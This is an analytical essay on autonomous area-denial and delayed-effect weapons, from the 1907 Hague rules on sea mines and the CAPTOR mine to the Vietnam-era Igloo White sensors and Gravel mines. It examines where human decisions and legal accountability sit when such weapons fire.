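# Autonomous area-denial and delayed-effect weapons: who decides when they fire

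## What these weapons are and where the human decision sits

Area denial means making ground, water or airspace too dangerous for an enemy to enter. Armed forces often do this with delayed-effect weapons, which people put in place or launch and which do their harm later, at a time nobody set in advance. Sea mines, land mines scattered from aircraft, sentry guns and drones that circle until a target appears all work this way. People choose the place and the kind of target beforehand, and a sensor often triggers the firing when nobody is watching.

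Suppose that on Monday an army engineer buries and arms a pressure mine beside a footpath because her commander expects an enemy patrol to come that way. She leaves, and the patrol takes another route. On Wednesday the fighting moves elsewhere, and on Thursday a farmer walks out to check his field and steps on the mine.

Three events in this story need separate names. Activation is the last human act that leaves the weapon able to fire without further human action, which here is the engineer's work on Monday. Engagement is the firing of the weapon at a particular person or object, which happens on Thursday when the farmer's weight compresses a spring. The point of effect is the place and moment at which force reaches a person or object. It nearly coincides with engagement for a buried mine, but the two can be further apart for a weapon that launches a missile or torpedo. The footpath mine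 is victim-activated, meaning that the person it injures sets it off. A command-detonated mine fires on an operator's signal, so a human acts immediately before the explosion. For the footpath mine, the last such act came three days before the explosion, and the engineer and her commander knew only what they had learned about the path by then.

### Fixing a place and time, or fixing a kind of target

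Richard Moyes described how such weapons work in *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. In his model, a sensor produces data about its surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the data meet certain conditions. This sequence runs inside what Moyes calls an envelope, a stretch of space and time without human involvement. In the footpath mine, the pressure plate is the sensor and the spring does the analysis by either compressing far enough or not. The envelope is a few centimetres wide and has no end date.

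The envelope depends on the targeting process rather than the hardware. A drone might fly for six hours but search for targets for only ten minutes, and those ten minutes are the relevant period for control.

Moyes contrasts these weapons with guns, artillery shells and ordinary bombs. A commander who orders a shell fired chooses a "where and when", having judged that the target is there. The weapon needs no model of the target because it can be aimed at anything with a location. Even if the intelligence is wrong, the shell misses or a computer does the aiming, a person has decided to use force at that place and time. A commander who lays a naval or land mine has fixed only a "what". The same is true of a commander who uses missile-defence systems and some guided missiles. Armed forces value these weapons because they can strike things whose position nobody knows, react faster than a person,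 and keep a threat in place long after troops leave. Whether a mine should therefore count as an autonomous weapon is disputed, although Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the definition favoured by the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) covers even land mines.

The target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon fire, takes the place of a commander's own observation of the target. Many land mines use weight. Some anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source, some torpedoes use sound, and some missile-defence systems use a radar signature. In Moyes's illustrative figures, an anti-personnel mine fires under a load of more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kg.

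A profile can match things its designers did not mean to target. Treaties define an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but a spring set at 10 kg responds equally to a soldier, a child, a goat or a cart. Raising the threshold to 150 kg spares nearly everyone on foot, but a tractor or bus would still set off the mine. Moyes treats every profile as an approximation of what its designers intended, and he expects results to differ more from that intention as time passes and more things come within the sensor's range.

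The risk to civilians depends as much on a weapon's surroundings as on its design. Suppose a munition fires once, at the first vehicle with a warm engine, on a road used by three military and seven civilian vehicles. If each is equally likely to come first, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 70 per cent. Adding ten more civilian vehicles raises it to 85 per cent, even though the munition is the same. A commander therefore needs to know everything nearby that fits the target profile, not just the intended targets, and how many of each there are. A narrower profile would help, but some enemy vehicles would give readings just outside it and pass unharmed, so designers have a military reason to keep profiles loose.

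### The legal rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaty rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules also apply to acts of violence with a defensive purpose.

The rule of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the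 time". A warship almost always qualifies, but a bridge may stop qualifying once the enemy no longer uses it. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 41 also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are helpless from wounds, and a pressure plate cannot detect either condition.

Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, which are of three kinds: attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Mines raise difficulties mainly under the last two.

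Proportionality applies even when the target is a lawful military one. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the rule gives no formula for weighing one against the other. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the comparison therefore requires human judgement, which a calculation can inform but not replace.

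Article 57 also obliges anyone planning an attack, or deciding to launch one, to take all feasible steps to check that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and hold back if they expect the harm to be excessive. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to apply to the footpath mine, because by Thursday nobody was near the path to notice either problem and nobody had the means to cancel the attack. How serious this difficulty is depends on whether the law tests the commander's judgement at activation or at firing, and lawyers disagree about that.

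Article 49(3) of the Protocol limits how far these rules cover mines at sea. They apply to naval warfare only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and otherwise leave the law of war at sea unchanged.

### Meaningful human control

None of these articles mentions human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" came into the debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to British policy. A minister had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that promising human control commits a government to nothing, because somebody always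 sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and so every weapon meets the promise, even a land mine. The organisation asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would require that people have adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, that a human operator take a positive action to start the attack, and that those responsible answer for the outcome.

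A later paper by Article 36, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), bases the idea on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts him, without understanding why, is not really exercising control. The paper expands the earlier requirements to include predictable, reliable and transparent technology, timely human judgement and some ability to intervene in time. Its most relevant claim for delayed-effect weapons is that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation always mean less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions change. The qualification about complexity is needed because a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a small patch of farmland.

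Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 concedes this and answers that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be no clearer until states spell out what they require. That seems fair, but the vagueness extends to the issue mines raise, which is how far a person may be from the act in distance or time. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, leave this open and allow that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, so someone could still use their wording to defend the engineer's three-day-old judgement.

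The words "over individual attacks" narrow what "meaningful human control" can mean, and Article 36 still used them in its 2016 paper. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase was also coming into general use without them, so that it could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. An army that keeps good records of its minefields controls its weapon system in some sense, but may have no control over any particular explosion. Even the full phrase depends on how much counts as one attack. If a commander may treat a season of explosions across a whole valley as a single attack, one decision in spring covers them all. Article 36 regards this stretching of the word "attack" as the main danger and argues that the law already expects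 human judgement at the local, tactical level. This is the reading of an advocacy group, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the 2013 paper itself acknowledges that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack.

### Distance between decision and consequence

Boulanin and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of distance, with autonomy in a weapon separating the human decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding. The gap in time may last from hours to months. The gap in space is uncertainty about where, within an area, the force will fall. Both contribute to the gap in understanding, which is that the user does not know at activation who or what the weapon will hit, or in what surroundings. These gaps differ from physical remoteness. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone may be on another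 continent and still choose the target and the moment, which the engineer did not do despite kneeling on the exact spot.

Distance also removes the chance to hold back, because nobody is supervising the weapon when it fires on a target profile. A soldier watching the path could let the farmer go by. He could also spare an enemy he could lawfully shoot, out of mercy or because the war in that valley was plainly over.

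Experts disagree about the extent to which better technology could fix this. Some of the experts Boulanin and colleagues consulted think a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. Others think the law requires human judgement whatever the machine can do. Both groups accept three kinds of control as a minimum for now: limits on the weapon itself, such as its targets, area and running time; limits on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and a person's ability to supervise it and step in. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. A buried mine receives human input only at those earlier stages.

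### Five questions, and a pressure mine

Five questions bring these ideas down to a particular weapon:

1. Who chose the area?
2. Who chose the target profile?
3. How long does the weapon stay live?
4. Can anyone recall it, that is, switch it off or withdraw it after activation?
5. What does a human know when it fires?

The commander and the engineer chose a single spot beside one path for the footpath mine, which is the most control that a simple pressure mine allows. An army can add to that control by keeping people away. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires forces to place certain land mines inside a marked perimeter, with fencing and military personnel to keep civilians out. Article 36 points out that the mine keeps working after the fence has rotted or the guards have fled, leaving civilians responsible for avoiding it.

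The manufacturer set the profile. An engineer with only one model of mine available cannot change its 10 kg threshold, and can decide only whether such a crude profile is acceptable on this path.

Some mines have a self-destruct mechanism that blows them up after a set time, or they self-deactivate, meaning they can no longer fire once a component such as a battery stops working. The simple pressure mine has neither feature, so nobody sets how long it stays live. It remains so until something sets it off, someone clears it or its parts decay, which can take decades.

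No one can recall it from a distance either. Someone has to come back, find it and dig it up, which depends on an accurate record of its location and safe access to the ground.

When the mine fires on Thursday, the commander knows nothing about the farmer and may never learn that it has gone off. Boulanin and colleagues think human supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Supervising the mine on the footpath would require an observer and some way to stop the fuze, and a simple pressure mine has neither.

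## Sea mines: from the 1907 Hague rules to mines that launch torpedoes

The treaty rules on sea mines date from 1907 and grew out of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop for military and academic lawyers, describes thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports, heavy losses in both fleets, and damage to merchant shipping that continued after the war ended. China had not fought in the war, but its delegation at The Hague said that mines had killed hundreds of Chinese fishermen and sailors, according to a cable in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (*The Peace Conference*, 1907).

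The typical mine of the period was a moored contact mine, a buoyant case of explosive held below the surface by a cable attached to an anchor. It fires when any hull strikes it, whether a fishing boat's or a battleship's. If a storm breaks the cable, the mine may drift away still live. Navies also used mines with no anchor, which a fleeing ship could drop in the path of its pursuer.

Britain, with China's support, proposed to abolish floating mines and restrict anchored ones. According to Chatham House's summary, the dominant naval powers wanted a ban, while the emerging ones wanted to keep a cheap means of blockade and of slowing a pursuer. Hague Convention VIII was the compromise. Its preamble, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, states that the existing position "makes it impossible to forbid" automatic contact mines and sets out to restrict them instead.

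### What the 1907 convention requires

Under Article I, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless no more than an hour after its user loses control of it. Anchored contact mines must become harmless once they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. Article I doesn't limit how long a mine can stay armed while it remains anchored.

The one-hour limit was a compromise between letting a warship escape behind its mines and protecting merchant ships that came the same way later in the day. During that hour, a mine could still sink any ship. The hour starts when a person loses control of the mine, so the drafters had tied how long a weapon could stay active to human control long before armies fitted land mines with timers.

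Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite this rule as a precedent, sometimes too broadly. In her *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that the convention banned all sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving human control. The one-hour limit covers only unanchored contact mines. Under Article I, a navy could lay an anchored minefield and leave it in place for the rest of the war, provided that any mine that broke loose became harmless. The convention therefore supports only the narrower claim that governments limited how long a weapon could act alone when nobody could say where it would be.

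Article II forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes the ban easy to avoid, because a commander can nearly always name a warship or troop transport that might use the same port.

Article III contains the main protection against anchored mines. Belligerents must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time, which the article doesn't specify. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the belligerent must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". The warning thus replaces surveillance, but the navy that laid the mines decides when military needs allow it. That navy has a reason to delay, since a minefield the enemy knows about is easier to avoid.

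Neutral states that mine their own coasts must warn shipowners in advance under Article IV. When the war ends, Article V requires each power to do its utmost to remove the mines it laid, and to tell its former enemy the position of any it anchored off that enemy's coast. Article VI required powers whose mines could not yet meet the convention's technical conditions only to convert them "as soon as possible", and again set no date.

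### The world wars and the International Court of Justice

Article VII did the most to weaken the convention, because it makes the convention apply only between parties, and only if every belligerent in the war is a party. Russia fought in both world wars and had not ratified the convention, so it did not strictly govern either war as a whole. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both wars amply showed that the rules were insufficient.

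The scale of those campaigns supports his view. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway to trap German submarines. In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which fired when a steel hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field. The 1907 rules covered contact mines, so they did not apply to these. In 1945 American aircraft dropped about 12,000 mines into Japanese harbours and straits. The operation was called Starvation, which shows how little the protection of commercial shipping counted at the time.

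The International Court of Justice later held that the duty to warn of mines also applies in peacetime. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. The Court never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. It based this duty on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on Convention VIII, which it treated as a wartime treaty.

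A state can therefore be responsible for a minefield it knows about but did not lay. The Court also limited what a victim may do, holding that Britain acted unlawfully when it returned in November and swept 22 mines without Albania's consent. Chatham House's summary suggests that this part of the judgment may carry less weight now, because the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships a right of passage through international straits.

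The second case arose from the covert American mining of Nicaraguan harbours in 1984. The Court held in 1986 that a state breaches humanitarian principles underlying Convention VIII if it lays mines without any warning where foreign ships have a right of access or passage. Both judgments depended on what a government knew and whom it told, not on the type of fuze, so the duty to warn is easier to apply to new weapons than the one-hour rule is.

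It is less clear whether the rest of the convention binds every state. Oleksii Plotnikov, a Ukrainian lawyer, notes that only 28 states have ratified it and that the Court never declared it customary law, which binds states without their signature. He nevertheless concludes, in *International Law on Naval Mines* (2025), that its rules express customary principles such as distinction and precaution, and that they can extend to influence mines, which fire in response to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure wave. He relies partly on military manuals. The British and New Zealand manuals don't distinguish between contact and influence mines, and he found no manual that exempts influence mines. However, several others don't address the question, and manuals are better evidence of a navy's stated policy than of its practice. Lawyers at Chatham House take the more cautious view that the convention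 is customary law for contact mines and that general humanitarian law regulates other mines.

### CAPTOR: a mine that listens and releases a torpedo

Influence mines made it possible to set a minefield to ignore some vessels. A bottom mine rests on the seabed, usually in less than 200 metres of water, and compares its sensor readings with a stored signature. Its owner can set it to detonate for a large steel hull but not for a wooden fishing boat. Some models also accept a coded signal that arms or disarms them, or destroy themselves after a set time. A charge lying 1,000 metres down cannot damage a submarine near the surface, so rising mines, designed for deeper water, send the warhead to the target.

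The Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", took this approach furthest during the Cold War. The US Navy had it in service from 1979 to 2001. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine, a capsule holding a Mark 46 homing torpedo. The mine then moored itself in deep water and operated without human involvement. It listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When its electronics classified a sound as a submarine within range, it released the torpedo, which searched with its own sonar.

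The torpedo could run about 7,300 metres. If the mine could detect submarines equally well in every direction, one capsule threatened a circle of some 167 square kilometres, whereas a contact mine threatens only a ship that touches it. The torpedo could also strike kilometres from the mine and minutes after launch. At 28 knots, the lowest speed given for the torpedo, a run to full range takes about eight and a half minutes, during which the submarine moves and another vessel may come within range of the torpedo's sonar.

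| Question | Moored contact mine of 1907 | CAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | The commander who ordered the minefield; a broken cable could undo the choice | The commander who planned the field, allowing for a torpedo run of several kilometres |
| Who chose the target profile? | The manufacturer: any hull that struck hard enough | The navy and its engineers: the sound of a submerged submarine |
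| How long did it stay live? | No fixed limit while anchored; it had to go dead on breaking loose | Months, with battery power as the limit |
| Could anyone recall it? | Only by sending a ship to sweep or recover it | Only by recovering it, so far as published descriptions show |
| What did a human know when it fired? | Nothing, unless someone was watching the minefield | Nothing about the particular submarine |

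CAPTOR's target profile protected civilians far better than the contact mine's, largely because almost every submarine belongs to a navy and almost no civilians travel underwater. But no acoustic profile could detect that a ceasefire had begun, or that a submarine belonged to a state outside the war and had strayed into the minefield.

As target profiles narrowed, lawyers and navies became more willing to leave mines unattended for longer. The 1907 negotiators let a drifting mine that could hit anything stay active for only one hour. According to Chatham House's summary, a mine that can discriminate should be programmed to attack only lawful targets, and so need not deactivate even if it breaks loose. That argument relies heavily on the profile, because control still weakens the longer a mine is left unattended. The change is clearest in how long people would allow mines to stay active, since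 an anchored contact mine could already outlast its war, whereas a battery-powered mine stops sensing when its battery dies.

The US Navy's planned successor, Hammerhead, keeps the moored capsule and replaces the torpedo with the newer Mark 54. The Navy has planned for large uncrewed submarines to lay it. If such a vehicle arms its mines without a further order, the last human act takes place at the port it sailed from, perhaps days earlier, instead of at the minefield.

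### The Black Sea since 2022

Mines appeared in the Black Sea soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Estonian cargo ship Helt sank near Odesa on 3 March, allegedly after a drifting mine hit it while it was anchored. In September that year, a mine that had apparently broken from its mooring damaged a Romanian minesweeper off Romania's coast. In the autumn of 2023, explosions that observers attributed to mines damaged at least three neutral merchant ships.

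Nobody has established publicly whose mines these were. Russia's security service claimed that hundreds of Ukrainian defensive mines had snapped their cables. Ukraine replied that Russia was deliberately setting mines adrift, including Ukrainian ones it had seized in Crimea in 2014. Plotnikov finds that neither government has officially confirmed laying mines or told other governments where its danger zones are. A senior Ukrainian naval lawyer has said that Ukraine did notify Russia, but the public notices Plotnikov cites announce closed ports, not minefields. Plotnikov concedes that Ukraine would be in breach of Article III if it were a party. He also treats it as known that no Ukrainian mine has hit a commercial vessel in Ukrainian waters, but his evidence doesn't establish this, because he firmly says elsewhere that the mines are hard to attribute.

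The work of clearing them has fallen largely to states outside the war. Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey formed a joint mine-clearance group in 2024. HotNews.ro's *România, Bulgaria și Turcia extind operațiunile de deminare din Marea Neagră* credits it with neutralising more than 150 drifting mines by July 2026, but Fakti.bg's *How Bulgaria, Turkey and Romania are protecting the Black Sea and NATO* gives the same figure for "explosive devices", most of which Turkey dealt with. The looser description fits better with the Bulgarian navy's count in Darik News' *Шест мини и три дрона са унищожили българските ВМС от 2022 г* (2026). The Bulgarians destroyed two drifting mines in each year from 2022 to 2024, and found none in their waters between the start of 2025 and July 2026. However, a drifting mine turned up in Turkish waters in the weeks before that count.

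Explosive sea drones now worry these navies more than mines do. Some lose their control link and drift with live charges, and Bulgaria has destroyed three. In CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war is threatening*, the Romanian navy captain Mihai Iordache says, "Four years ago, we were ready for one drifting mine." His navy now prepares for tens of drifting drones. The report also cites a NATO estimate of four to five hundred Black Sea incidents in 2026, against fewer than 50 in 2025, but the total combines drones, mines and attacks on ships, so it gives little indication of how many involved mines.

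A drone that has lost its operator and still carries a live charge resembles the weapon the one-hour rule addressed. The rule's text covers only contact mines, but Plotnikov argues that its principles can also apply to sea drones that work like mines, and that a state that leaves such drones waiting near an enemy coast should have to remove them when the war ends. This is one lawyer's argument by analogy, and others group sea drones with warships instead.

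### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and merchant ships then largely avoided the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. For weeks even allied governments disagreed about whether Iran had mined it. Rigzone's *Mines Across Hormuz Would Create Lethal Barrier* reports that Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, said on 12 March it was becoming "clearer and clearer" that Iran was laying mines, while his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, said the next day there was "no clear evidence" of it.

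Press counts of the mines from unnamed officials also varied. Hilotin's *Hormuz Strait tensions* cites the Wall Street Journal's count of about ten and CNN's of a few dozen. In April, when the mines' positions were still not public, Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines* reported that Reuters' sources had said about a dozen. Iran owns a rising mine, the EM-52, which listens for a ship and fires a rocket-propelled warhead up at it, but these counts do not show which types of mine Iran used.

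Uncertainty about where mines lie was part of their effect. Jon Pentreath, a retired British rear admiral, told Reuters that even the threat of a minefield is enough to stop commercial ships. A state can therefore close a strait with a few mines, or with a credible rumour of them, and it would lose much of that advantage by giving full notice of where they lay. This means states are most tempted to neglect the duty to warn in the waters where neutral ships most need warning.

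A mine-hunting crew typically needs several hours to detect an object, classify it, fix its position, identify it and neutralise it. Crews can also sweep for influence mines by towing gear that imitates a ship's magnetism or noise. The gear matches the mine's target profile, so the mine fires harmlessly. Either method is almost impossible under attack, according to Caitlin Talmadge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so clearing the mines may have to wait until the fighting ends.

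US Central Command announced on 11 April that it had begun clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The Whistler's *U.S. Says It Has Begun Clearing Mines From Hormuz* noted that the claim had not been independently verified at the time. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that on 27 August the command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said US forces had cleared the internationally recognised shipping lanes. If Iran laid only a dozen mines, clearance averaged more than 11 days per mine, probably because most of the work was proving that other stretches of water were free of mines.

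Cooper's claim covered only the lanes, not the whole strait. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) contrasts it with President Trump's broader claim about the strait and with Tehran's claim that only Iran knows where the mines are. Within days of Cooper's announcement, *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) raised the possibility that Iran could replace the mines with rocket-launched ones, without sending out a boat.

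### Plans for the Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin in June 2024 that he wanted to use uncrewed craft to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", which would delay a Chinese invasion fleet for about a month while other forces arrived. A Pentagon programme called Replicator, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. China could deny the same waters with an older weapon, the sea mine, and Kazianis estimates that it has up to 100,000 of them.

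Critics have questioned whether the plan would work and who would control the weapons. Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued in *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) that Ukraine's experience transfers poorly to the Pacific because small drones that work across a front line lack the range to reach the Taiwan Strait from American bases. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, objected that Pentagon statements left it unclear whether Replicator would include weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

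Paparo said the capabilities were classified, so outsiders cannot tell how long such a craft would search for targets after losing its link, or whether it would then disable itself. Those details matter more here than they did for CAPTOR, because the Taiwan Strait is a busy commercial route and an invasion fleet might include civilian ferries and cargo ships. A target profile broad enough to include those ferries would also match ships that had nothing to do with the invasion.

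## Air-dropped mines and electronic sensors in Laos and Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent soldiers and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through the forests of Laos. Laos was officially neutral, and the United States did not allow large numbers of its ground troops there, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. From late 1967, the United States tried to close the trail from the air. Aircraft scattered small mines that exploded when someone stepped on them and needed no human decision after release. In the same valleys, aircraft dropped sensors that reported sounds and vibrations to analysts in Thailand, who could request an air strike. Each strike required several human decisions.

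In January 1966, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested that the Pentagon build a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire and strongpoints. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was then looking for an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the barrier would take six or seven divisions and up to four years. William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, wrote in his memoir that no fence would be foolproof without men to cover it by fire.

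McNamara gave the idea to JASON, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon. Deitchman, one of the study's leaders, recalls in *An Insider's Account* that he and five JASON members worked out the basic scheme in an afternoon. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) divided the proposed barrier into one zone against people on foot and another against trucks. It estimated the running cost at about $800 million a year, mostly for mines and cluster bombs, excluding new factories and lost aircraft. McNamara gave President Johnson an estimate of about $1 billion for the whole barrier, including a fence across Vietnam.

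US Marines began building the fence in 1967, but the Pentagon abandoned it. The air-supported part in Laos went ahead under a series of code names, the best known of which is Igloo White. It supported seven bombing campaigns between late 1968 and spring 1972.

### From a vibration to an air strike

Colonel Jesse Gatlin of the US Air Force watched the system at work in March 1968 and described it in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968). Aircraft dropped the sensors beside roads in strings of four to eight. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibration, while most acoustic sensors hung from trees by their parachutes and picked up sound. When a truck passed, each sensor transmitted its own identifying code. An EC-121, a converted airliner that circled for eight hours at a time, relayed the signal to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand.

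At the centre, a computer printed a new sheet every five minutes for each of four target assessment officers, most of them lieutenants. Each sheet covered 50 minutes and showed how much of each minute every sensor had been active. The officer looked for sensors along a string that had activated in order. He calculated the vehicles' speed by dividing the distance between two sensors by the time between their first activations, and estimated the number of vehicles from how long each sensor stayed active. In Gatlin's example, the officer inferred that five trucks were heading north at 17 km/h. At that speed, a truck would take about three and a half minutes to travel between sensors a kilometre apart.

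A convoy moving at 17 km/h covered 1.4 km between printouts, so the officer had to predict where it would be when aircraft arrived. He sent his estimate to an operations room, which relayed it to an airborne command post. If the controllers there thought the convoy worth pursuing, they sent a forward air controller, a pilot in a light aircraft who looked for the trucks and could call in an attack. The officer, the controllers and the pilot each judged the target, though only the pilot could see it.

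The officer's evidence was unreliable. Thunderstorms, gunfire, animals and oversensitive equipment all set off sensors, and a sensor that sent no signal might be broken, badly placed or beside an empty road. Of the 886 sensors dropped in the main truck area between December 1967 and 23 March 1968, only 177 were still working on the last day. The Navy aircraft that dropped many of them missed the planned spot by an average of 262 to 715 metres along the line of flight, depending on the fortnight. Analysts used photographs to plot where each sensor had landed, but any remaining error affected the prediction. A 20 per cent overestimate of the distance between two sensors made the estimate of the convoy's speed 20 per cent too high.

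Officers also seldom found out whether they had been right. In January 1968 the centre reported more than 1,200 possible truck movements, and pilots confirmed 79. Another 740 went unconfirmed because of bad weather, strikes already under way, a shortage of aircraft and similar causes. In another 374 cases, pilots looked but saw nothing. If only those 374 cases and the 79 confirmations count as real checks, pilots found trucks about 17 per cent of the time. That figure may understate the officers' accuracy, because drivers often turned off the road and switched off their lights when they heard a plane.

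Between December and 24 March the centre reported 3,964 possible targets. Pilots confirmed 446 of them, and aircraft attacked 370. Every officer Gatlin interviewed wanted more reports back from pilots. Officers rarely learned the result of their work, and he found that the lack of confirmation made them less willing to declare a target.

The pilot's check was valuable, but the system did not always include it. During the siege of Khe Sanh, an American base in South Vietnam, the centre passed 2,377 suspected targets to the Marines, who fired artillery at such targets when they had enough ammunition. In February 1971 an Air Force general, William Evans, told reporters that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets", so aircraft used area weapons to cover the zone where the trucks should be. The JASON scientists' original design had already called for bombing about half a square kilometre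 of forest around an unseen platoon, in the hope of killing three in ten of its men.

A person still chose the place and time of these attacks, which is Moyes's test for a conventional strike. But that person could know only that a pattern of signals resembled a convoy. The sensors could not show who was driving, what the trucks carried or who else was nearby.

### Gravel and Dragontooth

Gravel was a small, cloth-covered mine that could injure a person's foot or damage a truck's tyre. Dragontooth, which American jets first dropped in the main truck area on 5 March 1968, had much the same effect. The JASON scientists wanted Gravel coloured to match the clay or dead leaves of the trail, which would also make it harder for any civilians to avoid.

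The plan called for some 20 million Gravel mines a month. About 13 million of these would cover roughly 250 square kilometres in the zone aimed at people on foot, or one mine for every 19 square metres. Actual use is harder to establish, but Gatlin records 253 flights to lay mines and similar munitions in January and February 1968.

A third device, the aspirin-sized button bomblet, was meant to make a noise rather than injure anyone. An acoustic sensor would pick up the bang and signal that someone was on the path. A footstep set off both the bomblet and the Gravel mine, but after the bomblet went off, an officer could still decide what to do. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, calls these noisemakers "gravel" and notes that they caused no casualties. That description does not fit the larger mines that both wartime reports call Gravel.

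The planners gave Gravel mines two lifespans. One version, intended for roads, was supposed to self-deactivate within 24 hours, because American-backed teams might need to watch traffic or plant larger mines there. The planners accepted that these teams could not work in an area while its mines were live. The other version had no self-deactivation. The planners assumed it would last about 30 days before damp ruined it, after which aircraft would sow the field again, but they acknowledged that this figure was untested and asked for experiments.

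Gatlin describes the munitions as self-deactivating by design but gives no measurements of how long they lasted in the field. His sensor figures are a reason for caution about any such design. The sensors also had timers meant to end their working lives, but these proved unreliable, and one acoustic sensor that should have lasted about ten days kept transmitting for 55. This is not direct evidence about the chemistry of a Gravel mine, but it shows how far equipment rushed into this campaign could depart from its specification. The campaign began more than a decade before the 1980 rules on remotely delivered mines.

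The American ambassador in Laos exercised fairly strict civilian control over the area before mines were released, but his authority ended once they were on the ground. He had to approve every new string of sensors and the mines that went with it, even where he had already agreed to the general location. A reply took three or four days on average, and one request had waited more than two weeks. Air Force officers complained about the delays.

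| Question | Gravel and Dragontooth mines | Sensor-cued strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | Air Force planners, with the ambassador's approval | An officer predicted it; controllers and sometimes a pilot accepted or rejected it |
| Who chose the target profile? | The designers: pressure from a foot or tyre | Engineers chose what the sensors detected; the officer decided which patterns meant trucks |
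| How long did it stay live? | 24 hours or about 30 days on paper | The attack lasted minutes, but unexploded bomblets could stay dangerous for decades |
| Could anyone recall it? | No | Yes, until the aircraft released its weapons |
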